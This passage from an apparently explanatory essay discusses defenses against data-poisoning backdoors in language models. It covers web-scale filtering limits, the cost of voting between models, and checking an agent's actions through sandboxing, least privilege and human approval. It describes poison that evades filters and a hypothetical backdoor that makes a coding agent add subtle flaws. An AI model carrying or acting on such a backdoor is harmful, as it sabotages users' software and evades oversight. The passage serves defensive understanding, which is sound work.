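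They also cite the 2025 study as showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues reported that their pretraining attacks did not.

### Defenses at web scale

Filtering training data is harder for language model developers than it was for network operators. Nobody can read billions of documents, and if a filter removes 90 percent of the poison, the attacker can try to publish ten times as much. Poison written as ordinary prose, with a common file path as its trigger, is also hard for a filter to detect. Bouaziz and colleagues have shown that the trigger doesn't even have to appear in the training data. Developers can give more weight to trusted sources, but pretraining depends on large amounts of text from people they don't know.

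Voting between separately trained models would be very expensive. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2 percent of the data, even if all the models agreed before the poisoning.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. The developer can run it in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. TaintCheck similarly watched for the harmful action itself. This works best when the harmful action is easy to identify, like running a program from an unknown server. A backdoor that made a coding agent add subtle flaws to software would be harder to catch, and Hu and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make one as durable.
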